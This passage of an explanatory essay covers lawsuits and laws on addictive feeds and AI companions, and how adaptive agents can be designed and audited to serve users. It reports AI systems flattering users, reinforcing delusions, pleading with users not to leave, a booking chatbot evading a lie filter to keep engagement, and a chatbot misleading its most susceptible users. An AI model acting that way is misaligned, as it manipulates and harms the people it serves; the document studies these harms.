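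In August, Meta settled a larger case in which states accused it of designing addictive products for children. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) reports that Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories. Meta also agreed to change Facebook and Instagram, according to ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). The sum shows how seriously Meta took the risk of losing, but a settlement doesn't establish that the allegations were true.

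On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others.

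The states allege that OpenAI misled consumers about these risks. They want damages, penalties and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. OpenAI replied that it has parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that Florida had already sued in June and that the company also faces dozens of private suits.

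OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in 2025 because the model flattered users, so it has already accepted part of the factual background to the states' case. The states would still have to show that the company misled people, and that version was live for only a few days.

Families had earlier sued Character.AI, which lets people talk to artificial characters. The best-known suit came from Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after months of conversations with a character. She alleged that the company had designed its characters to seem human and draw children into intense relationships, without adequate safeguards. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. In January 2026 the company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no jury decided what had caused the boy's death. Kentucky sued Character.AI the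 same month.

| Case | Design or conduct at issue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico against Meta | Misleading statements about children's safety | Jury finding |
| Young woman against Meta and YouTube | Endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications | Jury finding |
| States against Meta | Addictive design aimed at children | Settlement |
| Families against Character.AI | Human-like characters, intense relationships with minors, weak safeguards | Settlement after an early ruling |
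| Eight states against OpenAI | Excessive agreement, simulated compassion, misleading safety claims | Allegations |

### State laws on feeds and companions

California's SB 976 and New York's SAFE for Kids Act, both passed in 2024, restrict "addictive feeds" for minors. Both laws broadly define these as feeds that select or rank posts using information about the user or their device, so nobody has to show that a feed is addictive. The laws therefore cover a feed based on what a teenager has watched, but not posts in date order from accounts she chose to follow, regardless of how hard she finds it to stop using either.

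Both laws let parents consent to an addictive feed. Without their consent, platforms also can't send minors notifications from such feeds overnight or, in California, during school hours. From January 2027, California's law requires companies to make a reasonable effort to determine which users are minors. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the rules for applying it.

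The laws on AI companions focus on disclosure and emergencies. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion apps to tell users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. The apps must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

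California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires a similar procedure. A company must disclose that its companion is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. When the company knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take measures to prevent sexually explicit content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their losses or $1,000 per violation. The law excludes video-game characters that talk only about the game and can't discuss subjects such as self-harm.

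An earlier version of SB 243 would have required companies to prevent companion chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards that encourage more use. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. The law therefore covers whether users know what they are talking to, but not what the software optimises. That is a serious limitation, because labelling advice as machine-written didn't reduce its influence in the sycophancy experiments.

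### China's draft on emotional dependence

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services that would bar companies from making it a design goal to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or induce dependence. Services would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. They would also have to provide an easy way to exit, and couldn't obstruct a user who asked to leave. The exit rules apply far more clearly than the American laws do to a companion chatbot that pleads with users to stay.

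Under the draft, companies would also have to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. Protecting users this way would require monitoring them closely. Because the available methods are unreliable, a company would probably interrupt some users who were fine and miss others in trouble, while collecting sensitive information about both. European law places tighter limits on such monitoring, at least in schools and workplaces.

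### Free speech, vague terms and proof

American companies often argue that their feeds and chatbots produce speech, which the First Amendment protects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform as engaging in protected expression when it arranges posts by its own content standards. The Court expressly left open whether this also holds for algorithms that respond only to how users behave, as many engagement optimisers do.

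A federal appeals court applied this distinction to California's feed law in September 2025. It refused to block the law's addictive-feed restrictions as a whole, because whether an algorithm expresses anything depends on facts about that algorithm. But it blocked a requirement to offer minors a setting that hides like counts, because this rule singled out a particular kind of content. In the Garcia case, the judge said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Neither ruling settles how far the First Amendment protects adaptive software.

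Platforms also rely on Section 230, a federal law that shields them from liability for what their users post. The Los Angeles court let claims about the platforms' own features go ahead but excluded harm from users' posts. This defence is weaker for a chatbot company, since its own software writes the replies.

The complaint about vague terms seems stronger against European law than against the American feed laws. A company can check whether its feed uses information about a user, but can't easily predict whether a companion will cause "significant" harm. The American laws are more precise, but they cover harmless personalised feeds and miss harmful features that don't rank posts. The Digital Fairness Act would combine the two approaches, with a general ban on manipulative interfaces and a list of ten practices that are always illegal.

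Causation is hard to prove because, as described earlier, trials of quitting social media found small average effects, and the evidence on teenagers is disputed. Courts and legislators have several ways to deal with this. The Los Angeles jury had to decide only whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in one woman's harm, and small average effects are compatible with serious harm to some people. A state that sues over misleading safety claims can focus on what the company knew and what it told the public. The AI Act requires only that harm be reasonably likely, so an authority can act before anyone is hurt. None of these approaches supplies the missing scientific evidence, and a verdict for one plaintiff doesn't show what feeds do to teenagers in general.

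### Practices that no rule clearly covers

Hidden difficulty changes designed to keep adults playing are probably legal in most places, as is matchmaking that arranges wins and losses for the same purpose. Neither ranks posts, so the feed laws don't apply, and a few extra minutes of play are unlikely to count as significant harm under the AI Act. The Digital Fairness Act could require an off switch for either, but only if the maker designed the feature to encourage compulsive use or should have foreseen that it would.

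Agents can also estimate a person's mood without biometric data. The EU's definition of emotion recognition doesn't cover a system that infers sadness only from the words someone types, so neither the classroom ban nor the duty to inform applies. The ban would therefore allow a school chatbot to adapt to despair inferred from a pupil's messages, but not to a frown detected by a webcam. Data protection law still limits what a company may do with the information.

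Flattery of adults is another gap in the law. A chatbot can disclose that it is artificial, respond properly to suicidal messages and still tell a user that he was right in every quarrel. If the company made misleading claims about safety, a state could sue over those claims, as the eight attorneys general have done. The flattery itself is hard to challenge under the AI Act without evidence of significant harm.

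The Digital Fairness Act's banned practices include repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. This might cover a companion that begs a user three times not to leave, but it probably wouldn't cover a single, well-timed promise of "one more thing", even though such a promise works better than begging at getting users to stay.

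## How can an adaptive agent be designed and tested to serve its user?

The law largely leaves companies to decide whether to change difficulty secretly or flatter adults, so a lot depends on what designers build and test before release. They can let users set the agent's goal, forbid it some ways of influencing the user, reward it for something better than time spent, or build in stopping points. These remedies have been studied much less than the problems, and one of them, a reminder to go to sleep, increased the late-night use it was meant to reduce.

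### Letting the user set the goal

Jenova Chen designed the game flOw (2006) so that players choose the difficulty as they play. The player steers a small sea creature through layers of water, with more dangerous opponents further down. Eating one kind of organism takes her down a layer, and eating another takes her back up. She can therefore change the difficulty without stopping to open a menu, and the game doesn't have to infer whether she is bored or frustrated.

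The maths game mentioned earlier provides some support for letting players choose the difficulty, since medium difficulty worked best only when players had chosen it themselves. Giving pupils this choice suits a tutor less well, because they often mistake easy practice for effective practice. A tutor could show the pupil its estimate of her skill, recommend a harder set of questions and let her refuse.

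*BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) gave people control over a whole feed on the social network Bluesky. The user describes in ordinary words what she wants to see. A language model suggests sources and rules, which she can edit, then scores each post from 0 to 10 against those rules and removes any that score 0. She also chooses how much relevance, recency and popularity count in the ranking. The system doesn't infer her interests from the posts she likes or lingers on.

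Fifteen people used Bonsai for a median of 11 days. One was glad they could like or repost something without worrying about being shown more like it. Annotators who checked a sample of posts judged 70% relevant to the user's instructions and said 7% should have been excluded.

The main drawback was the effort required. Four participants worked hard on their feeds and found it worthwhile, and five left a good-enough feed mostly alone. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either stopped using it or built a new one. Some preferences, such as a sense of humour, were also hard to put into words. One participant wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write that down when other people had to live through it.

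All but one of the participants were academics, and there was no comparison group, so the study shows that such feeds are feasible but not that they make people better off. If even these volunteers often didn't want to keep editing, most users will probably stay with the company's default.

Simpler controls can also help. A tool called MyTime let people schedule limits for apps they considered a poor use of their time. It cut use of those apps by 21% and left use of other apps unchanged (El Malki et al.).

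### Restricting the levers and changing the reward

A designer can rule out some tactics even if they would improve the agent's results. Duolingo's algorithm chooses among reminders that people wrote in advance, so someone can read every message it might send. Nobody can do that for a chatbot that writes its own replies, but a developer can still set a rule such as "when the user says goodbye, say goodbye and don't ask a question". This rule would stop the chatbot from promising "one more thing" as the user leaves, and it is easy to test.

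Under such rules the agent is still rewarded for keeping people talking, so it may find a way round them, as the booking chatbot did when researchers filtered out its lies. A designer who restricts what the agent can do therefore has a reason to change the reward too.

Some platforms ask users whether a post was worth their time, then train a model to predict the answers for posts nobody was asked about. El Malki and colleagues also cite an experiment in which ranking antidemocratic posts lower reduced hostility between political parties without making the feed worse to use. But predicted satisfaction is still a proxy. If one post in a thousand gets a survey answer, the answers for the other 999 have to be predicted, partly from the same clicks and viewing times that were unreliable guides to what users valued in the old system.

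Delayed outcomes are closer to what a learner wants, but they provide far less data. A pupil may produce thousands of clicks in a term and only one exam mark. It therefore makes sense for the agent to adjust lessons using daily answers, and for its designers to use exam marks to decide which version of the agent to keep.

### Learning when to suggest a break

Saig and Rosenfeld's *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) treats a user's interest as a limited resource that a feed can use up. Their method learns when to suggest breaks so that people keep using the service over the long term. It relies on Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to model predators and prey.

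A simpler version with invented numbers shows why a company might want people to stop. In this version, interest (I) can reach 100. Each day it regrows by 0.4 × I × (1 − I/100) and the feed uses up a fixed share of it.

| Share used up each day | Level at which interest settles | Daily use |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25 | 7.5 |
| 20% | 50 | 10 |
| 10% | 75 | 7.5 |

If breaks reduce the share from 30% to 20%, daily use rises by a third. But the company has no reason to reduce it further, because use would then fall. A user who would prefer the 10% setting therefore won't get it.

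Saig and Rosenfeld assume that long-term engagement and wellbeing are closely linked, but the sections on social media and chatbots gave reasons to doubt that the two always go together. Saig and Rosenfeld also call their model stylised and say more work is needed to establish how well it fits reality.

### The sleep reminder that kept people up

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on a large short-video platform in China that asked people to stop watching late at night. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week in 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost ended for each user once one of the videos appeared in their feed. A typical feed contains about 400 videos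 a day, so the campaign changed at most about 0.25% of a treated user's recommendations.

The researchers compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. The treatment group's use was 14.75% higher between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% higher overall, although only 18% of treated users had received a reminder. Night use remained about 4% to 7% higher over the next eight weeks, and overall use remained about 1% higher for six weeks.

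Luo, Yao and Zhang call their explanation forced exploration. If the algorithm underestimates how much a user likes celebrity videos, it rarely shows her any, so it gets little data to correct the estimate. When the campaign puts one in her feed and she watches it, the algorithm raises its estimate and recommends more videos of related kinds, which keep her on the app after the campaign has ended.

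Several findings fit this account. Recommendations shifted towards categories already popular with people who watched celebrity videos. Live streams, which the ranking change didn't affect, gained no viewing time. If the videos had simply been persuasive or novel, their effect should have faded sooner.

Other findings fit the theory less well. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by only 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards, compared with nearly 4% for games in both periods. The theory also predicts larger changes for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, but the differences between these groups weren't statistically significant. The evidence doesn't fully rule out the possibility that the celebrities made the whole platform more appealing. The evidence that use increased is therefore much stronger than the evidence about what caused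 the increase.

The study didn't measure sleep or wellbeing, so it can't show how much harm the extra viewing did. But the campaign was meant to reduce viewing, and viewing rose. A platform could reduce this risk by showing a plain notice outside the feed and keeping people's reactions to it out of the training data. That would block the proposed mechanism, but the experiment didn't test this fix. Lawmakers who require break reminders shouldn't assume they reduce use.

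### What a good test measures

The platform could detect this failure because it had a control group. An adaptive agent needs a holdout group, a random sample of users who stay on the non-adaptive version. Twitter kept one on a chronological feed for years. The company should compare everyone assigned to each version, including people who later switch the adaptation off. If the company drops those people from the analysis, the adaptive version will look better because people who disliked it are no longer counted.

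Treating one group of users can also affect the holdout group. On the video platform, treated and untreated users supplied data to the same recommendation system, so the control group's feeds may have changed a little too. Luo, Yao and Zhang point out that this would make the measured effect too small. A company can avoid the problem by freezing the holdout version or training it only on the holdout group's data.

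The test should measure an outcome that the agent doesn't optimise, such as scores on a delayed exam or whether people regret the time they spent. If a team tries thirty versions and keeps the one with the least reported regret, the team has optimised for that outcome itself. Part of the result is luck, so the team should test the chosen version again on new users.

Averages can hide harm to a few people, as they did when a chatbot learned to mislead only its most susceptible users. The company should therefore report results separately for groups it has reason to worry about, such as children, isolated people or those who say they struggle to stop. Noshin and colleagues estimate that 1.4% of the Reddit discussion they studied raised concerns about addiction. An average satisfaction score would hide a minority complaint like this, although the 1.4% figure doesn't measure how many users are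 addicted. The company has to choose the groups in advance, because testing 20 unaffected groups gives about a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect if the tests are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate.

Some effects appear only after people stop using the agent. A pupil may have learned to solve problems or only to follow hints, and a lonely user may have more friends or fewer. The company should contact people weeks later, including those who quit early, because they may have left over the very problems the follow-up is meant to find.

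Finally, the company should explain the adaptation and let people choose whether to keep it. The default can distort this choice. If 90% keep the adaptation when it starts on, but only 30% turn it on when it starts off, most people are accepting the default. Requiring everyone to choose, with neither option preselected, is a better way to find out what they want.

### A worked audit

In this invented example, a company sells a maths practice app to adults. It randomly gives 10,000 users an adaptive version and 10,000 a fixed version for 12 weeks, then ends everyone's access. Four weeks later, 8,000 people from each group take a test. Before the trial, the company decided to report separately on the 10% of users who had said at sign-up that they struggle to stop using apps.

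| Measure | Fixed | Adaptive | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes a day | 25 | 27 | +8% (5% to 11%) |
| Delayed test, out of 100 | 61.0 | 61.2 | +0.2 points (−0.4 to 0.8) |
| Regret the time spent, all users | 13.0% | 13.9% | +0.9 points (−0.05 to 1.85) |
| Regret the time spent, users who struggle to stop | 22% | 31% | +9 points (5 to 13) |

The company can conclude from the first row that adaptation made people use the app more, but not that the extra use was a benefit. Over 12 weeks, people in the adaptive group each spent nearly three extra hours on maths.

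The test shows that those hours produced little or no extra learning on average. The interval rules out a gain as large as the one in the Taiwanese programming course, which would be about 3 points here if scores have a standard deviation of 20. The company can't conclude that the app teaches nothing, because both groups used it. A few users may also have gained while others lost.

The regret figures justify changing the adaptation for people who struggle to stop. They don't show that the adaptation caused addiction, and regret depends partly on how the question is worded. The company would have missed the problem if it had looked only at the average change, which isn't quite statistically significant. A rise of 4 points in this subgroup would have been much weaker evidence. If the company had picked the subgroup out of 20 after seeing the results, the result might well have been due to chance.

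Suppose the company then explains the adaptation to the people who had it and asks whether they want to keep it. Among users who struggle to stop, 40% do, compared with 75% of the others. Many people evidently value something that the test didn't measure, perhaps enjoyment. The company could reasonably offer the adaptation as an option, leave it off by default for users who struggle to stop, and test the new arrangement. It shouldn't advertise the adaptation as a way to learn more.

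### Benchmarks for chatbots

An audit like this takes months, and a developer may release several models in that time. Benchmarks are much faster. *DarkBench* (2025) tests chatbots for "dark patterns", design tricks that work against the user. The researchers asked 14 models 660 questions each and used other AI models to judge the answers.

Dark patterns appeared in 48% of conversations on average, ranging from 30% to 61% depending on the model. Llama 3 70B scored 97% on user retention, which here means encouraging the user to feel a bond with the chatbot. "Sneaking", such as changing the meaning of a text while rewriting it, was the most common pattern overall at 79%, and sycophancy was the least common at 13%.

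These scores come from 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer ones. The low sycophancy figure also depends on the questions asked, since Cheng and colleagues found much more sycophancy in models from roughly the same period.

*DarkBench* recorded one answer to each question, so it can't detect attachment that builds over weeks. The audit of companion apps' farewells came closer to real use, because a simulated user chatted for a while before trying to leave. A developer could extend that method by repeating the same conversation with simulated users who seem lonely, confident or easily led, and checking whether the chatbot treats them differently. A good score would show only how the chatbot behaves with simulated users, so the developer would still need a trial with people.

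### Developers' published rules

Benchmarks need some standard of good behaviour. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers around the world now publish their own standards, although there is little independent guidance on how to write them.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. One of them is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Under the revised Spec, the model should approach questions objectively by default. A user can ask it to argue from a particular point of view, but it shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks she wants to hear it, which would be sycophancy.

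The Spec also warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think. If she is about to send an angry email, for example, it can point out that she might regret it. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

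Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the new Spec is broadly similar to the old one. He objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. That seems a serious weakness here, because the common cases are hard. A lonely user who asks to keep talking at 2 a.m. may need company or sleep, and respecting her agency doesn't settle which the chatbot should encourage.

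Anthropic uses its constitution to train its models (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026) but acknowledges that they may not always live up to it. OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully reflect its Model Spec. Published rules are still useful because outsiders can test a model against them. But they describe how a model should behave, and a model could follow them in every reply while the company's product team chooses notifications to maximise return visits.

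### What it costs, and who decides

Serving users can be expensive for a company that sells advertising. El Malki and colleagues report that Twitter's chronological holdout group saw about 38% fewer posts a day in late 2021. When Meta tried partly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. If only one company makes such a change, its users may spend that time on competitors' products instead, which is an argument for rules that bind all companies.

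Testing reduces use much less than acting on the results does. If adaptation raises use by 8% and the company withholds it from 5% of users, total minutes fall by about 0.4%. Some remedies may make up for the use they lose. Needy farewell messages made people more inclined to abandon an app, and a well-timed break may bring them back more often.

Another objection is that these measures are paternalistic. Adults may stay up late watching videos if they like, and a company that decides they would be better off asleep is imposing its own idea of a good life. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, note that measures to protect people often conflict with those that respect their autonomy. The objection also applies to making chatbots less affirming, since some users want the affirmation.

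The objection is weak against most of the measures described here. A target the user can set, an explanation of what the agent is doing and a limit she can remove all give her more choice. A company that stops its chatbot from pleading with her to stay takes away nothing she asked for. Leaving the agent unchanged isn't neutral either, because the company has already chosen what the agent maximises.

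People also sometimes want an agent to resist their requests. Noshin and colleagues quote a user with health anxiety who complained that ChatGPT supplied illness statistics on request and then offered more, which made the anxiety worse. A chatbot could ask such a user in a calmer moment how to handle these requests, then follow the user's answer until the user changes it.

The objection is strongest against limits that adults can't remove, such as a forced shutdown at midnight. Someone who works nights may have good reasons to watch videos at 3 a.m., and the app can't reliably distinguish them from someone who would rather be asleep. For adults, a limit that is on by default but easy to remove seems better. Children are different because parents and schools already make many such decisions for them.
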